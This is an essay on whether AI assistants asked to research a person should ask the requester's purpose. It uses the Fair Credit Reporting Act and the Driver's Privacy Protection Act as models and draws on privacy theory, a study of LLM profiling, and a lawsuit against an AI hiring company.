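# Asking why before researching a person: permissible-purpose laws as a model for AI assistants

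## What a person-research request is, and how public facts become harmful together

A person-research request asks an AI assistant to find and assemble information about a named or identifiable individual. The simplest version is "find out everything you can about this person," followed by a name. People have long taken such requests to private detectives, librarians and search engines. An assistant with web access can read many pages and return a single account of the person.

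Suppose the name belongs to Anna, who runs a small company and moved to a new town last year. Four people send the assistant that same sentence. One is a reporter who has heard that Anna's company cheats its customers. Another is an investor about to put money into it. A third has a first date with Anna on Friday and wants to know that she is who she claims to be. The fourth is her former partner, who was violent and is the reason she moved. Anna is not part of any of these conversations and has not agreed to any of the requests.

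If the assistant helps everyone, it helps the former partner, but refusing everyone would turn away three people with decent reasons and may leave the one with the date less safe. Should the assistant ask people why they want the information?

In two narrow fields, United States law already allows certain information to be released only to someone with a permissible purpose, meaning a reason that the law lists as sufficient. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers credit reports and similar files, and the Driver's Privacy Protection Act (DPPA) covers the records of state motor-vehicle offices. Access to these records is controlled, but most of what an assistant finds about Anna is already on the open web. We therefore need to know what there is to protect before borrowing the legal model.

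### Four harmless facts

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, calls the problem aggregation. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, Solove (2006) defined it as gathering together information about a person and wrote that "the whole becomes greater than the parts." Solove (2002) had earlier argued that the scattered records governments keep on someone from birth to death add up to a "digital biography," though no single office set out to write one.

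Here is how it might go for Anna:

1. Her company's website gives the town where it has its office.
2. A swimming club in that town has posted the results of a competition, and Anna came fourth in the 200-meter freestyle.
3. The club's timetable puts adult training at the municipal pool on Thursdays from seven to eight.
4. In a review of the café across the road, Anna wrote that she stops there by herself after every session.

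Few people would mind a stranger knowing any one of these facts. Together they place Anna alone in a particular café shortly after eight on Thursday, which she never said and which appears on none of the four pages. The reporter and the investor have no use for that information, but it is all the former partner needs to find her.

The third fact is not about Anna, so a rule that protected only "personal information" would not cover it. Someone who checked whether each of the four facts was safe to hand over on its own would hand over all of them. Brookings' *Databuse* makes the same point about the records people leave at toll booths and in shops, most of which are trivial individually and sensitive only when combined.

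American courts have mostly judged the privacy of each fact separately. Solove (2026), in *Against Privacy Essentialism*, calls this the "secrecy paradigm," under which a fact stops being private once the public has seen it at all. He points to two Supreme Court cases that departed from it. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the Court found a privacy interest in compiled criminal histories, even though a diligent searcher could have found the same entries in courthouses and police stations around the country. The Court distinguished those scattered records from "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information." In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in a long record of their movements, including movements in public, because the full record reveals their family, political, religious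 and sexual ties.

Both cases concern what the government may release or collect, so neither determines what a private company may compile for a customer. An organization of journalists lost the first case.

That makes aggregation difficult to use as a guide to action. Reporters, historians and auditors routinely combine facts from several places, and defenders of the data industry invoke the First Amendment and the right to think and do research when anyone proposes to restrict the practice. The concept also has no threshold. María Angel and Ryan Calo, the legal scholars Solove is answering, complain that his approach to privacy lacks clear boundaries. Solove replies that looking for a boundary distracts from the problems themselves, which may be fair for legal scholarship, but someone designing an assistant still has to decide how many facts can be combined before the harm begins. Aggregation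 explains how Anna's Thursday evening comes to light, but it doesn't help distinguish the reporter's compilation from the former partner's.

### Who may know what, and on what condition

Contextual integrity, a theory by Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, does better on that point. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information rather than secrecy. Patients who tell doctors about their symptoms and tenants who show landlords their finances give up no privacy, because those flows fit the norms of medicine and renting.

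Each such norm has five parameters. Take a physician who sends Anna's blood test to a specialist:

- The *subject* is the person the information is about: Anna, as a patient.
- The *sender* is the physician.
- The *recipient* is the specialist.
- The *information type* is a test result.
- The *transmission principle* is the condition on which the information passes, in this case medical confidence.

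If the test result goes to Anna's investor instead of the specialist, the flow becomes a violation, even though the result is the same. Nissenbaum rejects the argument that "public is public" for the same reason. One company that records the contents of someone's cart every time differs from ten shoppers who each glance into it on a different day. Moving court records from paper in a courthouse to the internet also changes the flow, as comparing all five parameters before and after the move shows.

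The sentence that Anna's four askers send covers little of this list. It names the subject, but "everything" leaves the information type open, and it doesn't mention the recipient's role or the transmission principle. Nissenbaum draws on two large survey experiments that she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which descriptions of a data practice proved ambiguous when they left out some of the parameters. An assistant that receives the bare request has to guess at the missing parameters, whether it answers or refuses.

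The theory also applies to conclusions that nobody published. Nissenbaum argues that lawfully holding data does not entitle a company to hold whatever can be inferred from it, though data companies commonly assume it does. Her example is the department store Target, which worked out from purchase records which customers were pregnant. Customers accept that a store knows what they bought, but in her view the norms that govern news of a pregnancy still apply to the inference. By the same reasoning, someone who may read a swimming timetable is not thereby entitled to know where Anna will be on Thursday. Nissenbaum also suggests that there may sometimes be a sound argument for tighter limits on the underlying data. That seems workable for purchase histories in a company's database, but it is hard to see how it would work for the timetable, which the club has to publish to attract swimmers.

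Nissenbaum's list of transmission principles includes consent, which is the most familiar, as well as notice, confidence, purchase and legal compulsion. One of her examples is the Fourth Amendment warrant, which only a judge can issue, and only on a showing of probable cause. A purpose rule has the same form, since it lets information of type X pass to Y on condition that Y has one of the listed reasons. The warrant is the most similar of her examples to a purpose rule because in both cases the person who wants the information has to give a reason, and someone else can reject it as inadequate.

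A purpose rule is not good just because it fits the template. Nissenbaum would judge it by the interests of everyone affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purpose of the particular context. She starts with a presumption in favor of settled norms, but concedes that critics may call this naïve, since a norm can be settled merely because it suits the powerful. The presumption gives little support for or against a rule for AI assistants, because people have had only a few years to work out what a chatbot may compile, compared with centuries for what a doctor may repeat.

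### What a compilation costs now

For most of history, people were protected largely by the effort it took to gather facts about them. The four facts about Anna were harmless partly because somebody had to care enough to find them all. Solove argues on the blog of his training company, TeachPrivacy, that aggregation was a problem long before AI and is now accelerating vastly.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Profiling for Pennies*. They sort exposure into three tiers. The first holds facts that a search turns up as stated, such as an email address. The second holds facts that a reader can infer from a single source, such as a blogger's city and rough age from her passing remarks. The third holds conclusions that can be drawn only by combining several sources, such as Anna's Thursday evening. Sixty people rated how invasive each tier felt in settings that included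 work, dating and client investigations, and the ratings rose from tier to tier.

The researchers then had an automated system, running on several commercial language models, compile profiles of 30 first authors from a computer science conference. All 30 had consented, and the system started with each person's name and main affiliation. Two annotators checked every fact by hand, and on the roughly 30% of samples that both labeled, they agreed more than 95% of the time. For comparison, three doctoral students did the same profiling task. In a second round, the subjects were 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, who checked the facts about themselves.

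| Who or what compiled the profile | Subjects | Facts per person | Facts correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Computer scientists | 96 | 93% | 21 min |
| System on GPT-4o | Computer scientists | 70 | 92% | 5 min |
| System on GPT-4.1 | Computer scientists | 101 | 79% | 14 min |
| System on Qwen3 Coder | Computer scientists | 19 | 78% | 2 min |
| Doctoral students | Computer scientists | 15 | 100% | 18 min |
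| System on GPT-4.1 | Volunteers | 68 | 92% | 6 min |

The paper's headline claim is over 90% factual accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3. Two of the rows above meet the accuracy and time figures, but the price is the one given for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose runs averaged about 21 minutes, so the claim combines figures from different runs. This matters little for the main finding, because the cost no longer deters anybody, whether it is one dollar or five.

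The accuracy figure is the share of compiled facts that were true and belonged to the right person. At 93%, a profile of 96 facts contains about seven errors, some of which may be true of somebody else with a similar name. The former partner can tolerate seven errors, but a single one could end the deal for the investor or for Anna.

Most of the profiles were also less intimate than the number of facts in them suggests. The largest categories were professional accomplishments and online presence. People in the rating survey scored accomplishments at 3.1 out of 7 for sensitivity, compared with 6.9 for a person's location. The system seldom found anything on health or finances. But it did work out one volunteer's weekly commute, family home location and likely income bracket from posts that were not sensitive individually. The volunteer was shocked and confirmed that all of it was correct.

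The choice of subjects probably inflates the results. Academics have an unusually large amount of public information about them, and Chen and colleagues say their figures may be an upper bound. The volunteers were a more mixed group, but there were only 30 of them, and the paper does not report that anyone in either group had tried to stay hidden, as Anna might. The age of the models has the opposite effect, since they date from 2025 or earlier and later ones are likely to do better. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) found no widely acknowledged benchmark for this kind of profiling, so there is no standard test to settle the matter.

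The researchers also asked the 60 raters whether a stranger who systematically profiles someone from public data invades that person's privacy. Answers ranged from "not an invasion" to "very severe." The question did not include the stranger's purpose, so some of the disagreement may come from respondents imagining strangers with different purposes.

### Purpose, identity, content and use

A law or an assistant can regulate four separate aspects of a request for information about a person: why the asker wants the information (*purpose*), who is asking (*identity*), what the asker seeks (*content*), and what the asker later does with it (*use*).

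Content is the easiest to police because it appears in the request. An assistant could decline to give anyone a home address, whatever the reason. That rule would not have protected Anna in the café, because nobody asked for an address and the assistant would have produced the damaging fact along the way. A content rule also treats the reporter and the former partner the same.

Establishing a requester's identity takes more work and settles less than one might expect. The former partner can prove his name with a passport, but the assistant learns nothing from the name unless it knows Anna's history. Identity is useful afterward, because people who have left their names are easier to find and punish.

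Purpose distinguishes the four askers at the moment they ask. But an assistant can't observe it, and the former partner can falsely claim that he has a date on Friday.

Use comes last, and it may not match even an honestly stated purpose. The person with the date may request a compilation in good faith, be turned down, and months later use it to wait outside the pool. Nissenbaum's five parameters do not include use. Anupam Datta, who worked with her on formalizing the theory, has urged her to add it as a sixth, noting how often American privacy rules on health and finance refer to it, and Nissenbaum writes that she is "increasingly persuaded." She worries about a company buying another and acquiring data that it could never have obtained by asking. In the FCRA and the DPPA, Congress put purpose at the center and wrote rules about the other three around it.

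## How the Fair Credit Reporting Act controls access by purpose

Congress passed the FCRA in 1970 to regulate businesses that kept files on people and sold them to lenders, insurers and employers. Senator William Proxmire, the bill's sponsor, described one company with dossiers on 45 million people that covered their drinking, adultery and marital troubles, based mostly on what their neighbors said. Kistler and Bhaumik (2026), two job applicants, recount this history in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, which accuses a maker of AI hiring software of keeping similar secret files.

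Consumer reporting agencies sell consumer reports, which contain information on a person's credit, character or way of life for use in decisions about credit, insurance, employment and similar matters. The best-known agencies are credit bureaus such as Equifax and TransUnion.

### One report, from request to decision

Suppose Anna closes her company and applies for a job running the accounts of a hospital. The hospital wants a consumer report on her, and the agency must first decide whether the hospital's reason is on the list. The U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* allows an agency to furnish a report in the following circumstances "and no other":

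- a court order, or certain subpoenas, such as one from a federal grand jury
- the written instructions of the person the report is about
- credit, which includes lending to the person and reviewing or collecting on an account
- employment, which includes hiring, promotion, reassignment and retention
- the underwriting of insurance
- a government license or benefit, where the law requires officials to consider the applicant's finances
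- an investor's, servicer's or current insurer's assessment of an existing debt
- a "legitimate business need" connected with a transaction that the person began or an account that she holds
- a few official uses, which concern child support, government travel cards and failing banks

The hospital qualifies under the employment purpose. For private buyers, the consumer reporting agency usually needs only "reason to believe" that they intend to use the report for a listed purpose. Nobody can observe intent, so the rest of the procedure is meant to make the buyer's stated purpose more reliable.

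The hospital may not obtain or use the report unless it has a listed purpose and has certified that purpose to the agency. The certification can be general or specific, so a hospital that hires every week can presumably sign one standing statement instead of a new one for each applicant.

Under the U.S. Code, the agency must also make buyers identify themselves, certify their purposes and certify that they will use the information for nothing else. Before it gives a new buyer a report, it must make a reasonable effort to verify the buyer's identity and certified uses. It may not provide a report if it has reasonable grounds for believing that the buyer will use it for a purpose that isn't on the list. A reseller must tell the agency who the final user is and what the purpose is, so the requirement still applies when a report passes through middlemen.

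The duty to verify applies to new buyers. If someone in the hospital's personnel office starts looking up neighbors after three years of honest requests, the agency has no express duty to check again, although it must stop providing reports if it has grounds for suspicion.

Reports used for employment are subject to additional rules, because Congress wanted the applicant to know about the report. The hospital must tell Anna in writing, in a document that contains nothing else, that it may obtain a report, and Anna must authorize it in writing. The hospital then certifies to the agency that it has done this and that it won't use the report in violation of equal-employment law. Anna can refuse to sign, but she may not get the job if she refuses.

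If the hospital plans to reject Anna because of the report, it must first give her a copy and a written description of her rights. This gives her a chance to point out that the bankruptcy in the file belongs to another woman with the same name. Lenders and insurers that reject someone because of a report must also give that person a notice naming the agency that supplied it. The Federal Trade Commission staff report *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2011) describes cases against Sprint and AT&T for omitting these notices when they demanded deposits or capped customers' charges.

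Congress made an exception for investigations that advance notice to the subject could ruin. When a federal agency is deciding whether someone may see classified information, the agency's head can suspend the notice by finding in writing that giving it would, for example, endanger a life, lead to the destruction of evidence or expose a witness to intimidation. The agency must tell the person once the investigation is over.

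The Act also restricts what a report can contain, even for a buyer with a permissible purpose. Most adverse items drop out after seven years, but criminal convictions do not. An agency can give an employer medical information only if it is relevant to the job and the applicant has consented in writing to the particular use. There is a narrow exception for coded information about medical debts.

Breaking these rules can be expensive. The Act has a separate section on obtaining information under false pretenses. Kistler and Bhaumik's complaint cites statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 per violation, plus punitive damages, and in 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could seek up to $3,500 for each knowing violation that formed part of a pattern. By then the FTC had brought 87 enforcement actions in 40 years, including one that cost the data broker ChoicePoint $10 million after it sold reports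 to identity thieves posing as customers. With so few official cases, enforcement depends heavily on people like Anna finding out that someone has obtained their report. The hospital has to tell her, but a man who lied to get her report is unlikely to.

### The reasons that Congress left out

The Act's list of permissible purposes does not include curiosity, journalism or checking whether a date is safe. None of the four people who asked the assistant about Anna has a clear right to her consumer report.

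Federal Trade Commission staff took it as obvious that a news reporter has no permissible purpose under the Act. They were explaining why state motor-vehicle offices should not count as consumer reporting agencies, although the FTC had once said they did when they sold records to insurers. Staff argued that if these offices were agencies, reporters could no longer get public information about individuals from them, and called results like this "absurd." They therefore kept government offices outside the Act, but reporting still isn't a permissible purpose where the Act applies.

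The list mentions investors, but that provision covers only those assessing an existing debt, so buying a share of Anna's company doesn't qualify. The staff took a similarly narrow view of business loans. A lender considering a small company's application may obtain a report on the owner only if the owner will be personally liable for the debt. An investor who wants Anna's credit history would do best to ask for her written permission.

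The person who has a date with Anna on Friday could also ask her to sign a consent form, since her written instructions are a sufficient reason on their own.

The Act's list also excludes the former partner, but only by excluding nearly everyone. It contains no test that would give the reporter access but not the former partner. This is tolerable for credit files, since reporters seldom need them and people can date without them. An assistant that applied the same list to everything on the open web would refuse three people with decent reasons in order to stop the former partner.

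### How far "legitimate business need" goes

The list includes a legitimate business need, but only if the need arises in connection with a business transaction "initiated by the consumer" or from reviewing whether the consumer still meets the terms of an account. Without that condition, which Congress added, almost any company could claim a legitimate business need to know more about the people it deals with.

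In 1998, a trade association of car dealers asked FTC staff when a dealer may obtain a customer's credit report. Staff answered that a dealer may do so when a customer offers to pay for a car by personal check or asks about credit to finance a specific purchase, but not when a customer is looking around, asking general questions about financing or taking a test drive. Salespeople have a commercial interest in knowing which visitors are worth their time, and a credit report would help them bargain, but staff rejected both reasons because the visitor hadn't begun a transaction.

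Under the provisions on reviewing accounts, a lender that already has Anna as a customer can look at her report to decide whether to change the terms of her account. In the staff's view, it can't do so to find out what else it might sell her. If the lender has no power to change the terms, as with most fixed loans, it can't use account review as a reason to look at her report.

Many of the private purposes on the list depend in this way on something the subject did: she applied for a job, asked for a loan or opened an account. This gives an agency more evidence than a sincere-sounding explanation would, because an application leaves a record and the subject knows she made it. Most requests for an assistant to research someone involve no such act. Anna agreed to the date, but she didn't ask the reporter to investigate her.

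Congress did allow one common use that the subject doesn't initiate. A lender can obtain information about Anna to send her an unsolicited credit card offer, but it receives only her name and address, an identifier that isn't unique to her, and other information that doesn't reveal her dealings with any particular creditor. The offer must be firm, meaning that the lender will honor it if she meets criteria set beforehand. Anna can remove herself from these lists for five years by calling a toll-free number, or until further notice by returning a signed form. Allowing a weaker purpose, but with less information and a right to opt out, is more flexible than using the closed list alone, and it is one of the Act's more useful ideas for anyone designing a check for an assistant.

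### When information becomes a consumer report

These protections apply only to consumer reports, and the definition of a consumer report is circular. The U.S. Code defines a consumer report as a communication by a consumer reporting agency, and a consumer reporting agency as a business that assembles or evaluates information on people to provide consumer reports.

The Act defines "consumer report" and "consumer reporting agency" in terms of each other, but it also defines a report by how its information is used. The information must bear on someone's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living, which excludes very little. It must also be "used or expected to be used or collected," at least partly, as a factor in deciding the person's eligibility for credit, insurance, employment or another purpose the Act lists.

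FTC staff say that names and addresses generally aren't consumer-report information unless somebody uses them to decide eligibility. So Anna's home address can fall under the Act when an insurer uses it to decide whether to cover her, and outside the Act when somebody just wants to know where she lives.

The Act thus protects information largely because somebody wants it for a reason that Congress approved. The hospital has such a reason, so it needs a certificate, Anna's signature and a notice. Her former partner has no approved reason, but he may be able to buy a profile of her without giving a reason at all. A credit bureau can't sell him its credit files this way, because it collected them for lending decisions. A people-search site that builds its profiles from public records and sells them to the general public is much less restricted.

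People-search sites rely on a disclaimer to operate outside the Act. They tell customers not to use the profiles for hiring, lending, insurance or renting, state that they are not consumer reporting agencies, and sell to anyone who pays. This reverses the permissible-purpose rule, because the sites forbid the purposes that Congress permitted and leave all others open, including curiosity and revenge.

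A disclaimer has to match what the business does, since the definition depends on actual and expected use. A site that advertises to recruiters should expect recruiters to buy. In the title of its 2013 guidance on background checks offered through mobile apps, which Kistler and Bhaumik cite, the FTC warned companies that just saying they are not consumer reporting agencies isn't enough. A site can make its disclaimer accurate if it stops advertising to employers, watches for customers who seem to be screening applicants and closes their accounts. This protects Anna from an unfair employer, but the site can still sell her address to the man she moved away from.

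The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over most of the rulemaking under the Act in 2011, said on its page *Small Business Review Panel for Consumer Reporting Rulemaking* that companies were using new methods to collect and sell personal data, and that it was considering proposals to treat many data broker activities as covered by the Act. It released an outline in September 2023. The law firm Kelley Drye explained in *CFPB Previews Proposals that Could Fundamentally Shift Data Broker Business* that the plan would expand the definition of a consumer reporting agency and limit brokers' freedom to share information without a permissible purpose. An analysis on JD Supra added that brokers would no longer be able to sell covered data for marketing or training AI. In *The CFPB Moves Ahead with FCRA Rulemaking to Rein in Data Brokers*, Kraczon (2023), a fellow at the privacy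 group EPIC, welcomed the outline as a major step.

The outline had no legal force and contained no specific wording for a rule. When Kistler and Bhaumik sued in January 2026, they described in some detail the law that protects people from secret dossiers. They relied on the old statutory definitions and CFPB guidance about hiring scores, and mentioned no rule on data brokers. This indirect evidence suggests that the circular definition still determines who needs a purpose.

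If the plan had turned people-search sites into agencies, they would have had to turn away every customer without a listed reason, including the reporter and the person with the date as well as the former partner. FTC staff called that consequence absurd when the records belonged to a government office. It seems less absurd for a company that sells home addresses for profit, though the reporter would lose a source in both cases.

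### Whether an AI company could be a consumer reporting agency

The lawsuit may provide the first useful answer about how the Act applies to AI. Eightfold AI, a company in Santa Clara, California, sells software that employers use to rank job applicants. The plaintiffs, Kistler and Bhaumik, allege that the company combines applicants' submissions, employers' own data and material from outside sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub, then scores each applicant from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success." Erin Kistler, who has about 19 years of experience in product and project management, applied for jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and says that she got no interview and never saw a report. The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold needed certifications from the employers and that applicants should have received the usual disclosures.

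Eightfold denies that the Act covers it. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company first argued that it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use. In its reply brief, which MLex covered in *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), it also denied compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports.

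The statutory definition of an agency has several elements, and a general-purpose assistant meets some of them more easily than others.

| Element | Eightfold | A general-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Works for fees or dues, or as a nonprofit cooperative | Employers pay | Subscribers pay, but some users may not |
| Regularly assembles or evaluates information on people | Disputed | Likely, if person-research requests are common |
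| Does so in order to furnish consumer reports | Plaintiffs say the scores exist for hiring | Usually not |
| Furnishes them to third parties | Disputed | The user who asked is a third party |
| Uses interstate commerce | Yes | Yes |

The dispute over assembling has a loose precedent from 1997, when Federal Trade Commission staff considered two businesses that helped lenders combine reports from several credit bureaus. The staff concluded that a company that merged the reports and sold the result was itself an agency, but a company that sold lenders software for merging the reports themselves was not. Eightfold wants to be treated as the second kind of company. The plaintiffs answer that it gathers outside data and draws on its own store of information about applicants across employers. They also cite the CFPB's 2024 guidance, which said that a developer could be assembling or evaluating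 information if it drew on sources other than the employer receiving the score. That was the CFPB's reading at the time, and courts do not have to adopt it.

*The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, a TechTarget commentary, sides with Eightfold. It argues that a business doesn't become a reporting agency just because customers store personal data in its database software, and that courts should first ask who gathered and analyzed the information. That question seems sensible, but the answer counts against a web-searching assistant. The user may supply only a name, while the assistant chooses the searches, decides which person of that name is the right one and writes the account, all on the AI company's computers. The AI company could reply that the user starts and directs every search, as with an ordinary search engine, but it would still look more like the firm that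 merged the reports than the firm that sold the software.

The element of purpose gives an AI company a stronger defense. Eightfold designed its scores for hiring, so their expected use is hardly in doubt. Developers build assistants to answer all kinds of questions, and a profile written for someone about to go on a date has nothing to do with eligibility for credit, insurance or a job. The defense weakens if the company advertises the assistant for vetting applicants or knows that many customers use it that way. The Act covers businesses that do this work "in whole or in part," even if it isn't their main activity.

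If a court found that an AI company was an agency, the company would have other duties besides checking purposes. An agency must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy," but the best systems that Chen and colleagues tested made several mistakes per profile. An agency must also show people their files on request and investigate information they dispute. A "file" means everything about a person that the agency has recorded and kept, however it stores it. An assistant that writes a new profile for each request may keep no file on Anna except fragments in strangers' saved conversations, and it is hard to see how she would inspect or correct those.

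The court has not settled any of these questions. The plaintiffs filed in a California state court, but Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) lists the case in federal court. Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* reports that the judge canceled an August hearing and will decide Eightfold's motion to dismiss on the written briefs, but has not yet ruled. Denying the motion would only let the case continue, and the ruling would concern a product built for employers.

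In the meantime, an AI company worried about the Act has a reason not to ask users why they want to know about someone. If a user says he is thinking of hiring Anna, the company expects an employment use, and whatever the assistant writes about her character starts to resemble a consumer report. One such answer wouldn't make the company a consumer reporting agency, but thousands might. The company could ask and refuse the covered uses, as people-search sites do in their disclaimers. The hospital would then have to go to a regulated agency, while the former partner could still use the assistant.

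## How the Driver's Privacy Protection Act controls access by purpose

Congress passed the DPPA in 1994 with people like Anna's former partner in mind. The FCRA does little to keep him from finding her, because Congress wrote it with lenders and employers in mind.

In 1989 an obsessed fan murdered the television actress Rebecca Schaeffer. Her home address was unlisted, but the fan had hired a private investigator, who got it from her California motor-vehicle record. EPIC's *The Drivers Privacy Protection Act (DPPA) and the Privacy of Your State Motor Vehicle Record* includes several other cases that senators described. A man in California copied the license plate numbers of five young women, got their addresses from the state and sent them threatening letters. Anti-abortion protesters in Iowa saw a car near a doctor's clinic, traced its owner and sent her a letter about the guilt of killing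 one's own child. She was a patient who had gone to the clinic to try to save her pregnancy, and she had miscarried by the time the letter arrived.

Senator Barbara Boxer, who sponsored the Senate bill, said that in 34 states anyone with a plate number and a few dollars could get the owner's name and home address from a motor-vehicle office. Congress also wanted to restrict states' sale of the records to marketers. South Carolina argued that the Act intruded on states' powers, but in *Reno v. Condon* (2000) the Supreme Court upheld it as a regulation of interstate commerce.

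### A ban with fourteen exceptions

The United States Code's *Prohibition on release and use of certain personal information from State motor vehicle records* (2023) bars state motor-vehicle departments from knowingly disclosing personal information from their records. This is information that identifies an individual, such as a name, address, telephone number, photograph or Social Security number. It doesn't include accidents or driving violations, so the Act doesn't stop a department from revealing a driver's speeding tickets.

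The department may release personal information for 14 uses, which fall into eight groups:

- *Government:* the work of any agency, court or police force, or of a private company acting for one
- *Vehicles and roads:* five uses, which cover safety, theft, recalls and vehicle market research; notice to owners of towed cars; employers' checks on commercial drivers; private toll roads; and anything else that a state's own law authorizes, if it relates to driving or public safety
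- *Litigation:* court and agency proceedings, including serving papers, investigating before a lawsuit and enforcing judgments
- *Insurance:* claims, fraud prevention, rating and underwriting
- *Business checks:* confirming details that a person has given to a business
- *Licensed investigators and security services:* any purpose that is already on the list
- *Research:* studies and statistics, if the researchers don't publish the personal information, pass it on or use it to contact anyone
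- *Consent:* three uses, which cover requests for individual records, bulk marketing, and requesters who can show the person's written consent

Departments must release records for certain federal programs on matters such as car theft and recalls. They can refuse any other request, even if its purpose is listed in the Act. EPIC gave Arkansas and Wyoming as examples of stricter states. Both released personal information only to the license holder, people with the holder's written permission, and courts, police and other agencies that needed it.

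The Act classes photographs, Social Security numbers and medical or disability information as "highly restricted." Without the person's written consent, a department can release these only for government, litigation or insurance uses, or to employers of commercial drivers. Access therefore depends on the type of information as well as the purpose. For example, a toll-road operator can get Anna's address but not her photograph.

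Of the four people asking about Anna, the reporter and the person with the date have no purpose that the Act lists unless she consents. The investor might rely on the provision for business checks, but only to confirm details that Anna supplied. If the address she gave was wrong, the investor could get the right one only to prevent fraud, pursue a legal remedy or collect a debt.

Neither the person checking whether Friday's date is safe nor Anna's former partner has a listed use, but the former partner can gain one by taking Anna to court. The litigation use covers serving papers on the other side, and its wording doesn't limit it to lawyers. If he sues her over money or custody, he has, at least on paper, a permissible purpose for getting her address, which is what she most needs to keep from him.

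EPIC finds it ironic that licensed investigators can still get the records, since Schaeffer's killer used an investigator to find her. The criticism is only partly fair, because investigators can get records only for the purposes the Act already lists, and finding an actress for a fan isn't one of them. But if the fan had said he planned to sue her, his investigator would have had a listed purpose, and the Act doesn't require investigators to check a client's story.

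The Act originally let states release records for marketing unless drivers opted out, but in 1999 Congress required drivers' consent beforehand. When the Act would otherwise forbid a release, the department may also mail a copy of the request to the person it concerns, who can then decide whether to waive her privacy. States don't have to offer this, but it leaves the decision to the person best placed to make it. Anna can tell whether a request came from her date or her former partner, which a clerk can't, and she would learn that her former partner was looking for her.

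### After the record leaves the office

An insurer that obtains Anna's record may pass it on only for a use on the list. But if she has agreed to let the state release her record to anyone who asks, whoever gets it that way may resell it for any purpose.

Other recipients who resell or share a record must note who received it and for which permitted use, keep these notes for five years, and show them to the motor-vehicle department on request. The Act doesn't require the department to keep a similar log of its own releases, and it doesn't give Anna a right to see the recipients' notes.

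EPIC reports that in 2001 the Connecticut Supreme Court held that the Act didn't apply to agencies that receive motor-vehicle records in the course of their normal work. A tax assessor's files, which drew on those records, were therefore open to the public.

The Act makes it unlawful to lie to obtain personal information from a motor-vehicle record, or to knowingly obtain or disclose that information for a use that isn't on the list. Knowing violations can bring a criminal fine, and the Attorney General can seek up to $5,000 a day from a department with a policy or practice of substantial noncompliance.

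The subject of the record can also sue. Anyone who knowingly obtains, discloses or uses her information for an unlisted purpose may have to pay her actual damages or $2,500, whichever is greater. The court can add lawyers' fees, and punitive damages if the violation was willful or reckless. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that people could recover money without proving actual harm. The case involved a bank that had obtained the records of 565,000 people in Florida to send them junk mail.

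But Anna can't sue until she finds out about the access. In *McDonough v. Anoka County*, EPIC argued that the time limit for suing should start when a person discovers the access, rather than when it happens. In 2015 the appeals court held that some claims had come too late but let many others continue. The plaintiffs included journalists, and the court found that the defendants' reasons for looking them up were not convincing enough to dispel the inference of an improper purpose. A pattern of lookups can therefore be evidence of purpose, but only if someone examines it.

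### Two purposes in one letter

The Act lists purposes one by one, but people often have several at once, a problem the U.S. Supreme Court faced in *Maracich v. Spears* (2013).

In June 2006, some car buyers complained to a group of South Carolina lawyers that dealers were charging them illegal administrative fees. One of the lawyers asked the state motor-vehicle department for the names, addresses and telephone numbers of people who had bought cars in Spartanburg County during one week in May. The lawyer cited the litigation exception and said the request was "in anticipation of litigation." This was true, since the lawyer wanted to know whether the practice was common enough for a group lawsuit. The department supplied the data.

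In August the lawyers sued 51 dealers on behalf of four customers, and by the autumn they were suing 324 dealers on behalf of eight. Many of the dealers objected that none of these customers had bought a car from them. The lawyers made further requests under the same exception, and between January and May 2007 they wrote to more than 34,000 car buyers.

The letters were headed "ADVERTISING MATERIAL" and described the lawsuit. Each included a reply card with questions about the recipient's purchase, and the only place to sign was under the words "I am interested in participating." One of the letters went to Edward Maracich, the director of sales at a dealership.

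Maracich and two other recipients sued the lawyers under the DPPA. The federal appeals court agreed that the letters were solicitation but ruled for the lawyers because the solicitation was "inextricably intertwined" with permitted work on the lawsuit. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning 5–4.

Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that the phrase "in connection with" litigation has no natural stopping point, because almost anything has some connection to a possible lawsuit. He looked for a limit in the rest of the Act:

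- The exception gives examples such as serving papers and enforcing judgments. Lawyers do these things as officers of the court, whereas finding paying clients is business.
- Congress dealt with bulk solicitation in a separate exception that requires the driver's consent. Lawyers could avoid that safeguard if the litigation exception covered solicitation too.
- The litigation exception allows access to Social Security numbers and medical information, and Kennedy didn't believe that Congress meant to release those to people looking for customers.

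He added that residents have no real choice about giving the state their information. EPIC's *Maracich v. Spears* describes a survey that found 55 categories of information in state motor-vehicle records, including tax records, passports and firearms permits.

The lawyers offered a compromise that would allow solicitation about a specific dispute but forbid general searches for clients. Kennedy replied that a lawyer could get around that limit by filing a placeholder lawsuit for a friend or relative.

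Under the majority's predominant-purpose test, the litigation exception doesn't apply if a reasonable observer could tell that the lawyers obtained, disclosed or used the data mainly to propose business to a prospective client. The letter itself may make this plain. If it doesn't, the court can consider the lawyers' whole course of conduct. Each use also needs its own justification. Kennedy thought requests made to investigate the dealers appeared permissible, but they didn't entitle the lawyers to advertise to the same people later. The Court left it to the lower courts to decide the letters' predominant purpose.

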